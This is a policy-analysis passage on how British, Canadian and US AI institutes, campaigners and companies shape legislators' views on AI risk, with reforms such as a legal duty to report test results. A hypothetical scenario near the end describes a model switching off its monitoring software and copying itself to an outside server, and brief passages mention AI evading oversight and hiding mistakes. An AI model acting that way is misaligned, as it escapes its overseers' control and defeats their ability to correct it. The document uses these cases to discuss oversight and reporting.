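Critics of the Alan Turing Institute say it missed large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The institute's remit has included AI since 2017, so nothing prevented it from telling ministers about them.

The technology writer Alex Chalmers made the fullest case in *How not to build an AI Institute*, an essay that Muffett (2025) reposted. He claimed that the institute's output did not mention language models until early 2023. He found a single reference to them in the 66 pages of its 2023 strategy, *Turing 2.0*. This was odd because the institute had presented the strategy as a response to models such as ChatGPT, according to Research Professional News' *Plan responds to “dramatic” rise in computer power*. Blair and Hague (2023) had already complained in *A New National Purpose* that the government's advisory channels did not pick up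 language models until ChatGPT was headline news.

Chalmers blamed the universities, whose senior computer scientists mostly specialised in other kinds of AI and doubted that this kind would improve much. Many fellows worked at the institute for only a day or two a week, and one former employee told him that some treated it as "a fancy coffee room". He relied heavily on anonymous insiders, some of whom may have held grudges, and a single paper could disprove his claim about the institute's whole output.

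The institute's evidence to parliamentarians is easier to check. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Michael Wooldridge, who helped run its AI programme, spoke to the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers. Big Innovation Centre's *Artificial Intelligence, Policy & Regulation* (2022) summarises his evidence, which covered the shortage of people with advanced mathematics, the very small number of black students who got top grades in it, and the need to invest in research. The summary does not mention language models. The group had asked for views on the government's AI strategy, so he was answering the question, but a warning about where the technology was going would have been relevant.

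The institute's senior researchers replied that language models had taken everyone by surprise. "Hindsight is a wonderful thing," Wooldridge said in 2023. Chalmers pointed out that British newspapers had covered OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, and so had a well-known annual report co-written by Ian Hogarth, who later chaired UK AISI.

The institute's own evidence to a House of Lords inquiry also weakens this defence. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) wrote that language models had interested AI researchers "for years prior to ChatGPT's launch", and called the release of GPT-2 an important turning point for models that anyone can download. The same document contains a better defence, which is that nobody understood why larger models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, and the companies disclosed little about their work. This is a good excuse for failing to predict how capable the models would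 become, but a weaker one for not telling Parliament that companies were building ever larger models and that nobody could say what would happen next.

The government is partly to blame. EPSRC's review panel found in 2023 that nobody had defined how the institute should provide input to government, so it is unclear whether the institute was ever responsible for watching for new dangers. Chalmers notes that the government's AI Council, whose members were mostly academics, also left language models out of its 2021 roadmap.

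By September 2023 the institute was giving fuller advice. It told the Lords that criminals might use language models to commit fraud and cybercrime and to get information about weapons, and it listed bias and environmental damage among the longer-term risks. It suggested that the government track large purchases of AI chips and set up a system for labs to share information. Its summary of the risks did not include loss of control. Michael Cohen had raised that risk with MPs in January, saying that superhuman AI could kill everyone, when he and fellow Oxford researcher Michael Osborne gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) inquiry.

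The case suggests that an institute can fail to mention a risk simply because its experts have a low opinion of the technology. No minister or sponsor seems to have asked the Turing Institute to keep quiet about language models. Times Higher Education reported that ministers later lacked interest in the institute's policy research, but that cannot explain what the institute left out in 2022.

### Company influence and catastrophic risk

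Some critics of AI policy say that companies use their influence to keep legislators from hearing about catastrophic risks. Others seem to say the opposite, that legislators hear too much about catastrophe and that this suits the companies.

The best evidence on how companies try to influence policy comes from interviews. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy about *regulatory capture*, when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence through academia. The experts were mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

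The sample was small, and the seventeen interviewees described what they believed or had seen, mostly in one country. Their interviews are good evidence of how companies might exert influence, but not of how often they succeed. The interviews also fit both complaints, because a company that sets the agenda could play catastrophic risk down or play it up.

AI labs' own warnings about catastrophic risk do reach British legislators. When the House of Lords debated superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had called the debate, began his case with a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI might help individuals develop biological weapons capable of killing millions. Three speeches in that debate and the December debate in the Commons cited Anthropic's public disclosure that hackers had used its model for large-scale espionage.

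Companies may have had more success in resisting laws. In the December debate, Shockat Adam, an independent MP, blamed "intense lobbying" for the defeat of SB 1047, the California safety bill that Google and OpenAI opposed. A lab can warn about a danger in public and still oppose a bill that would require it to act, so legislators hear about the risk but get little help with a remedy that would cost the labs money.

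### The Lords committee's complaint

In early 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made the opposite complaint in its report on large language models. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the government had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety" and should pay more attention to economic opportunities and near-term risks. It considered warnings about human extinction exaggerated and feared they would distract policymakers. It also saw a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture as a few companies raced to dominate the market.

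The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard from both kinds of institute at its first hearing, where Jean Innes of the Turing Institute and Ian Hogarth, then head of the taskforce that became UK AISI, sat on the same panel. The committee thought catastrophes less likely than cyberattacks or disinformation but did not rule them out. It called for compulsory safety tests of high-risk models, which would help with catastrophic risks as well as the more likely ones.

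Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, warned of "missing out on a potential AI gold rush". Carolina Sanchez of the technology firm Cambridge Consultants told Tech Monitor that clear safety rules do not hold innovation back, though slow procedures might. Industry observers were also surprised by the criticism, because the government had passed no AI safety law. It had mostly supported safety with money and ministers' attention.

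Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants in every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

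This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, but it only covers members of the public who had just read some headlines. People can worry about two things at once, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and an institute has a limited number of testers, so time they spend on one risk is not available for another.

In the UK Parliament, more immediate concerns sometimes crowd out extreme risks. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the December debate, defined its subject as AI systems that could directly harm or kill people, including by escaping human control. Most of the speakers who followed talked about chatbots, scams, jobs, deepfakes or copyright. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru gave most of his speech to superintelligence. Canadian MPs also preferred questions about chatbots.

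The complaint is much stronger against UK AISI, because the government explicitly removed bias from its remit. The committee may have contributed to this unintentionally. It had asked for more work on near-term security risks, such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, and on risks to society. A year later, the renamed institute gave more prominence to the security risks and dropped bias. However, there is no sign that Kyle was following the committee's advice, and there had been a general election in between.

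The warning about capture is harder to assess. Strict safety rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals that cannot afford to comply, but OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, which was aimed at the largest models. UK AISI depends on the labs for access and former staff, which is a more immediate concern and would exist even if the institute tested only for bias.

### How to recognise influence

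Timing can rule out influence, as it did for the amendments to AIDA that Canada's minister proposed before the institutes' researchers testified. But it can't establish influence, because even when a warning comes before a speech, the speaker may have got the idea somewhere else.

Shared wording is better evidence of a common source. Mohamed complained in December 2025 that "a sandwich has more regulation than AI companies", and about two months later Max Tegmark told Canadian MPs that their country had less regulation on AI than on sandwiches. Neither is likely to have copied the other. Mohamed had thanked the campaign group PauseAI for its help, and Tegmark runs another campaign group, so the line was probably already circulating among campaigners, though the wording doesn't identify the specific source.

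Citations show where a point came from when readers can identify both the speaker and the research cited. Lord Stevenson told the Lords in January that he was grateful to a research centre at Glasgow University, and referred the minister to its work on regulation. The University of Glasgow (2026) identified the research as Philip Schlesinger's. This is a well-documented case of academic research influencing a speech rather than a law.

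The hardest condition to meet is that no other source could have conveyed the same message. Lord Hunt quoted UK AISI's December 2025 report on the danger of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". The timing fits, the words are the institute's and he named the source. But Bengio's report and the head of MI5 had already warned Parliament about loss of control. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax had put the MI5 warning about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" into the title of another debate (Hansard, 2026).

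It isn't clear how the quotation reached Lord Hunt either. The House of Lords Library quoted the same report in a briefing for peers. Lord Hunt also thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, for its support, and ControlAI may have sent him the passage. If it did, the campaigners helped get the institute quoted in the chamber, and it would be a mistake to treat the two as rivals.

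UK AISI is most likely to meet this last condition when it publishes something only it could know, such as how long its testers took to break a model's safeguards. Nobody in either debate cited such a figure.

### Whom the speakers named

The table shows how many speakers in each debate named a source at least once. It covers everyone who gave a speech, including ministers, but not members who only intervened. The row for labs includes mentions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their chief executives, but not passing references to products such as ChatGPT.

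| Named in the speech | Commons, 10 December 2025 (16 speakers) | Lords, 29 January 2026 (11 speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 5 | 8 |
| Alan Turing Institute | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | 3 | 5 |
| ControlAI or PauseAI | 2 | 3 |
| Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell or Yann LeCun | 2 | 4 |

UK AISI comes first in both debates, but Lord Hunt was the only speaker to quote a warning from it. The other speakers mostly discussed the institute itself. Mohamed said it relied on companies' goodwill. Adam and Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, criticised its new name, though Adam exaggerated in saying it now dealt "solely" with cybercrime, biohacking and national security. The ministers in both Houses said it had tested more than 30 models.

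In the Lords debate on a moratorium on superintelligence, several peers used UK AISI as an argument against one. Two of the five speakers who wanted a moratorium or ban named the institute. So did all six of the others, who opposed a moratorium, doubted that one was possible or did not commit themselves. These six mainly cited it as a sign that Britain had something more practical to rely on. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, said he had concluded "after talking with colleagues" at UK AISI and the Turing Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable. His remark is the clearest sign in either debate that institute staff may have shaped a legislator's opinion. The conversations were private, and his conclusion counted against the most drastic proposal for reducing catastrophic risk.

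Hansard (2026) also records a misunderstanding that works in UK AISI's favour. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, wanted UK AISI and the Turing Institute to lead a national discussion because, "as bodies separate from government", they would carry more weight. The Turing Institute is a charity, but UK AISI is part of the government. If an experienced peer can make this mistake, others may also be treating UK AISI's statements as more independent than they are.

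The Turing Institute hardly appeared as a source of evidence, and nobody cited its research on any danger. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, cited a survey it carried out with the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which 72% of people said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The two peers who named the Turing Institute wanted it to host or lead discussions.

The counts cover only two debates, both called by members who were already worried, and politicians don't name everyone who has influenced them. UK AISI also gets extra mentions because ministers are responsible for it. In another exchange, published by Westminster Brief, a minister answered peers' questions about superintelligence by citing the institute's finding that AI capabilities had risen sharply over 18 months.

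### Campaigners and lobbyists

ControlAI works more directly than any of the institutes. Its staff meet legislators one at a time, explain the risk of extinction from superintelligence and ask them to support its campaign in public. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI's Leticia García Martínez, describes briefing more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures by May 2025. By January 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians backed the campaign, according to Lord Clement-Jones. Its proposals include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, licences for advanced AI and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment.

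In the Lords, Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster both thanked the group for its help. Both also said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause if everyone else agreed to one, and that the world had managed to agree on chemical weapons. Hassabis had spoken only the week before and had been in the news, so they could have thought of this separately, but a shared briefing is more likely. PauseAI similarly helped Mohamed prepare for the Commons debate and sent MPs a briefing beforehand.

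Campaigners can do things that UK AISI's civil servants cannot, such as asking a peer to call a debate or telling an MP which law to support. They can also leave out whatever doesn't help their case. Lord Strasburger cited a survey and reviews that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at between 5% and 20%, without saying that such estimates rest on little evidence. Lord Tarassenko gave a more balanced account, in which expert views ranged from that of Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may be close, to that of Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off.

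ControlAI can take some credit for getting peers to discuss a moratorium, but it did not get one. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, described UK AISI's tests, the role of existing regulators and plans for more data centres, but did not say whether ministers would seek a moratorium.

Company lobbying is harder to see. No speaker in either debate thanked a company for help with a speech. The corporate supporters of the all-party group that heard Wooldridge in 2022 included Deloitte, EY, PwC and two law firms, but no frontier lab. Lord Clement-Jones, the group's co-chair, told the Lords that he was a paid adviser on AI policy to another law firm, DLA Piper. He called for some of the strictest rules of any speaker, so this tie does not seem to have softened his views.

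The labs need debates less because they can talk to ministers directly, as they did with Burnham before his November 2026 statement. A campaigner who wants a new law has to persuade many legislators in public, while a company that is content without one only needs ministers to wait. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but by December 2025 the technology secretary was suggesting that there would be no general AI law in that Parliament, according to the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer. Successful lobbying could explain this change, but so could ministers wanting AI to bring economic growth and fearing that regulation would get in the way.

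## Rules that could make the institutes more independent

Britain and Canada could make their research institutes less dependent on funders without passing a general AI law. But most of the options would reduce one kind of pressure while increasing another.

### Longer grants and limits on sponsors

An endowment would give an institute the most protection from a funder that wants to redirect it. The institute would invest a large sum once and fund itself from the returns, so no minister could threaten its next grant. An endowment paying out 4% a year would need £500 million, as much as the whole Sovereign AI Fund, to replace the Alan Turing Institute's core grant, which averages £20 million a year. An endowment would also remove the public's main means of fixing a badly run institute. EPSRC, for example, got the Turing Institute to change its governance by making the next grant depend on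 the changes.

A notice period would be much cheaper. The institute would need reserves of £26 million to cover the gap for two years if it lost its core grant, and a single payment of about £15 million would bring its reserves to that level. The trustees could still lose an argument with a minister, but they would have time to look for other funders. Canada's research chairs already give professors similar protection through renewable five-year terms, but they don't cover the institutes' own staff.

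Limits on sponsorship would cost Vector very little if they applied only to frontier labs. Google is the only frontier lab among its paying sponsors and probably provides under 2% of its income. A cap on all corporate money would cost more. Cutting the industry share from 25% to 15% would have cost Vector C$4.2 million in 2024-25 and left it more reliant on governments.

Disclosure rules would be even easier to adopt. The US House of Representatives already asks witnesses from outside government to declare federal grants and foreign government payments related to the subject of a hearing. A Canadian committee could use a similar form and add corporate sponsors and research awards. MPs would have learned far more about the AIDA witnesses from such a form than they did from job titles. In Britain, the Lords committee that examined language models wanted stronger transparency measures at the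 institute now called UK AISI to guard against regulatory capture, according to the UK Government's response. Disclosure lets legislators ask about a conflict of interest, although it doesn't remove the conflict.

### The abandoned plan for UK AISI

UK AISI's main problems are ministerial control and dependence on the labs. The government once planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which means an act of Parliament would define it and a minister could not abolish it without Parliament's agreement. Ministers promised this in January 2025, when they agreed with a Commons committee that Britain needed AI legislation, according to FIN's *Government responds on governance of AI* (2025).

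SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim of the government's promise as strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers, which would not let it compel them. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, cited media reports that the planned bill would make the labs' existing safety promises binding and turn the AI institute into an arm's-length body, which the government funds but ministers do not run from day to day.

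By July 2025 ministers had stopped repeating the promise. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions in October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, described the institute's research.

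Arm's-length status would have been useful in 2026, when Burnham abolished the technology department. Ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). UK AISI was reassigned, but the move would have been simpler for a separate body with its own staff and budget.

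The drawback is that an outside body would be further from government and might find it harder to work with the intelligence agencies or get a letter to the prime minister on a Sunday, both of which UK AISI can do. The new status would not guarantee independence either, since the Alan Turing Institute's trustees still adopted the mission that ministers wanted.

### Separating tests from enforcement

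In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on all ten gaps it had identified, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop their release. The committee also stressed that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind its work. It is easier to add legal powers and protect that cooperation if a separate regulator holds the powers and UK AISI keeps testing.

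The argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies may be less open with people who can punish them. Suppose an engineer at a lab can't explain why a model sometimes hides its mistakes. The engineer might show the evidence to a UK AISI tester who could help find the cause. If the tester could also fine the company or block the model's release, the company's lawyers would probably want to see the evidence first.

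Aviation has long separated investigation from regulation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration makes and enforces the rules. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because the board might have to criticise that department. Britain also separates its air accident investigators from its aviation regulator.

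The campaign group ControlAI instead wants UK AISI itself to become the regulator and enforce safety standards. One good argument for this is that few people can test a frontier model, so a second body would have to hire from the same small group. Separation may also reassure the labs less than its supporters hope. If UK AISI passes its results to the regulator, a lab will treat it as part of the enforcement system, and if it doesn't, the regulator may miss the most important evidence. However, ControlAI's plan would have left the institute under the technology department, giving it more power over companies but no independence from ministers.

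Keeping UK AISI separate from the regulator looks like the better choice, as long as the law specifies which results the institute must pass on. A lab could then discuss ordinary flaws with the testers in confidence, knowing that only the most dangerous findings would go to the regulator.

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights also recommended a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Its report put equality and non-discrimination first among the key risks. A regulator responsible for those risks could cover bias, which ministers removed from UK AISI's remit.

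### The government's position since September

In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Narayan's next statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), came on 12 October, a day after news that the White House had lifted its objection to British tests. He told MPs that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. He said that ministers had worked with the labs and the US government to keep UK AISI's early access, and that the institute was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not propose a legal right to that access.

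Narayan did propose changes in other areas. Officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and ministers were considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and drinking water. One idea was to create a way to identify and report near misses, which would help address the committee's complaint about incident reporting, at least for essential services.

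Within days the government proposed a new clause for the bill that went further, according to the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). Smith wrote that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction any that refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have only one day to scrutinise such broad powers.

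This is the closest the government has come to statutory access, but the power depends on who uses a model, so it could come too late for UK AISI. The institute most needs to test models before release, when no British energy company is using them yet.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models tested independently before release. He told the BBC that Britain might pass a law and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials similarly feared that UK AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Reynolds also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Byrne answered that Parliament could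 still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Reynolds had reason to worry, since the American government had shown in September that it could interrupt British access at will. The size of the risk is harder to judge. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. The difference was only four percentage points, although the EU has a broad AI law and Britain does not. A compulsory test before release might cause longer delays than the rules behind those figures, but the figures are not evidence that companies abandon a large market as soon as it regulates them.

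Relying on goodwill is also risky, because it did not prevent the September interruption. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests giving UK AISI more work that does not depend on early access. For example, the institute could help set the standard for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and Britain's accreditation service could certify firms that meet that standard. This would make the institute harder to sideline, but it could also draw testers away from unreleased models, where the institute's evidence on catastrophic risk is hardest to replace.

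By convention, the government has two months to respond to a select committee's report, so its formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due in January 2027.

### Bills on US CAISI

Congress has not formally authorised the American centre, according to FedScoop. The executive branch created it and could close it. It survived the change of president in 2025, but with a new name and mission, as MeriTalk noted. Members of both parties have proposed giving it a basis in law.

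| Proposal in 2026 | Money for the centre | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, Senate, February | – | Voluntary standards and testbeds shared with national laboratories |
| Great American AI Act, House draft, June | US$100 million a year, 2027–2029 | Director chosen by the commerce secretary; certification of private auditors |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, House, June | US$20 million a year, 2027–2032 | Voluntary standards and tests; authorisation ends after five years |

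The Senate bill comes from a Republican and a Democrat, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The House draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a sponsor from each party. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary would appoint the director under the House draft. A future secretary could still choose someone who shared the administration's view of which risks matter.

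The same draft would require developers with more than US$500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models' risks and hire auditors certified by the centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This would spread the work among more experts, but each company would presumably pay its own auditor. The centre would have to be willing to decertify an auditor that was too lenient with a client.

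The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) deals mainly with the centre. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House science committee backed it unanimously in June, when the centre had at most US$10 million for the year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, who sponsored both House proposals, has said the centre probably needs close to US$100 million a year. Even the US$20 million would not be guaranteed, because Congress would have to approve the money each year, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

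A law would make it harder for a president to close US CAISI without Congress noticing, but it would do less to limit informal control by the White House. A legal duty to publish would do more than a larger budget to bring back the safety reports the centre has stopped releasing.

### Offices that work for legislatures

Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA in 1972, partly because members were tired of relying on the executive branch to explain projects that the executive wanted them to fund. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board, and the chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA produced about 750 reports. Committees requested the studies, and OTA's staff usually set out several policy options without recommending one, which made OTA one of the closest real examples of Pielke's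 honest broker.

The board protected OTA from presidents but not from Congress. Republicans won both chambers in 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and OTA, with a budget of about US$22 million a year, was easy to cut. Critics said its studies often came too late to inform votes and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also distrusted it because it had questioned President Ronald Reagan's plans for missile defence. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried to save it, but Congress ended its funding and it closed in September 1995. It closed even though Congress never repealed the law that established it, which shows that a legal basis does little to protect an office that loses its budget.

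Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has lasted longer. It began in 1989 with private donations, after its supporters failed to get public money. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. MPs, peers and outside scientists sit on its board. It is best known for POSTnotes, briefings of a few pages that summarise the evidence and make no recommendations. Doctoral students on short placements write many of them.

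POST's small size has probably helped it survive, since closing it would save little money and please few people. Two offices are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a body independent of ministers can still be vulnerable to the legislature it serves. A modern OTA that warned about loss of control over AI could lose its budget after an election, especially if one party came to associate the warning with the other.

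OTA was much better placed than POST to obtain secrets. Its board could subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote, and some of its staff had security clearance. The executive could still slow it down. OTA gave Congress a secret version of a missile defence study in autumn 1987, but OTA and the Defense Department did not agree on what the public could read until the following spring. POST has no comparable powers and relies on published research and on what experts will tell it.

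Neither office was built to test a frontier model, which takes specialist engineers, a lot of computing power and access to the lab's systems. A subpoena might produce a company's test records, but it would not provide an independent assessment of the tests' quality. Parliament would gain more from a few advisers with security clearance and a legal right to read UK AISI's unpublished results. They could tell a committee which questions to ask even when the relevant result is secret and so can't inform a public briefing such as Rough's for the Commons Library.

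### The same test result with and without a duty to report

A duty to report to the legislature would limit ministers' control over what UK AISI tells Parliament. The US National Transportation Safety Board has a similar duty. It must send Congress a copy of its budget requests and comments on legislation at the same time as it sends them to the president, so the White House cannot keep the board's views from Congress even if it disagrees with them.

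Suppose UK AISI tests a new model two weeks before its release. In 9 of 150 runs, the model switches off the software monitoring it and copies itself to an outside server. In the right-hand column of the table, a hypothetical law requires the institute to report such findings within 14 days.

| Step | Present arrangement | With a duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI tells the lab | The lab can dispute the result or ask for more tests, with no time limit | The lab has five days to correct factual errors |
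| The director judges how serious it is | The director uses his own judgement | The director applies a threshold set in law and records the reasons |
| Ministers find out | They can ask for more checks before anyone else hears | They receive the finding on the same day as Parliament |
| Parliament finds out | A minister announces it, or the institute publishes it | A committee cleared to see secrets gets the full result, and the public gets a summary |
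| MPs ask questions | The minister chooses the official and directs the evidence | The director must attend and explain the finding |
| The lab decides on the release | Nothing in law stops it | Nothing in law stops it, unless a regulator has that power |

Under the present arrangement, MPs can learn of a warning or incident quickly or slowly. Burnham read out the institute's warning of 29 November a day after receiving it. After the summer's incident at UK AISI, Narayan's written statement to the House came 41 days after the institute first noticed something wrong. The delay was not concealment, since the institute had published its own account in August and Parliament was in recess for much of that time. But no rule would have required Burnham or Narayan to act sooner.

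The duty would remove only some opportunities for delay. A cautious director could decide that nine runs out of 150 fell just short of the threshold, and one who owed the job to ministers might be more likely to. Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending, offers a model for reducing that risk. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons and serves a single ten-year term, so ministers cannot offer a renewal as a reward.

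Secrecy would be another weak point. The obvious recipient of classified findings is Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see such material, but the prime minister must clear the committee's reports before publication and can have sensitive passages removed. Its report on Russian interference reached Downing Street in October 2019 but was not published until July 2020, after an election and a long wait for new committee members. A 14-day deadline would therefore have to cover both the secret version and the public summary.

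A short deadline also has a drawback, because early results can be wrong. The model might have copied itself only because the testers set up the server badly. A public alarm could then hurt the company and make MPs doubt the next warning. The institute would have to report its uncertainty along with the result, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in their November letter.

The labs' reaction matters most. A company that now shares an unfinished model in confidence would know that a bad result could reach Parliament before the model's release. If access remained voluntary, the company might not let UK AISI test the model until after release. Parliament would then get prompt reports, but on fewer unreleased models.
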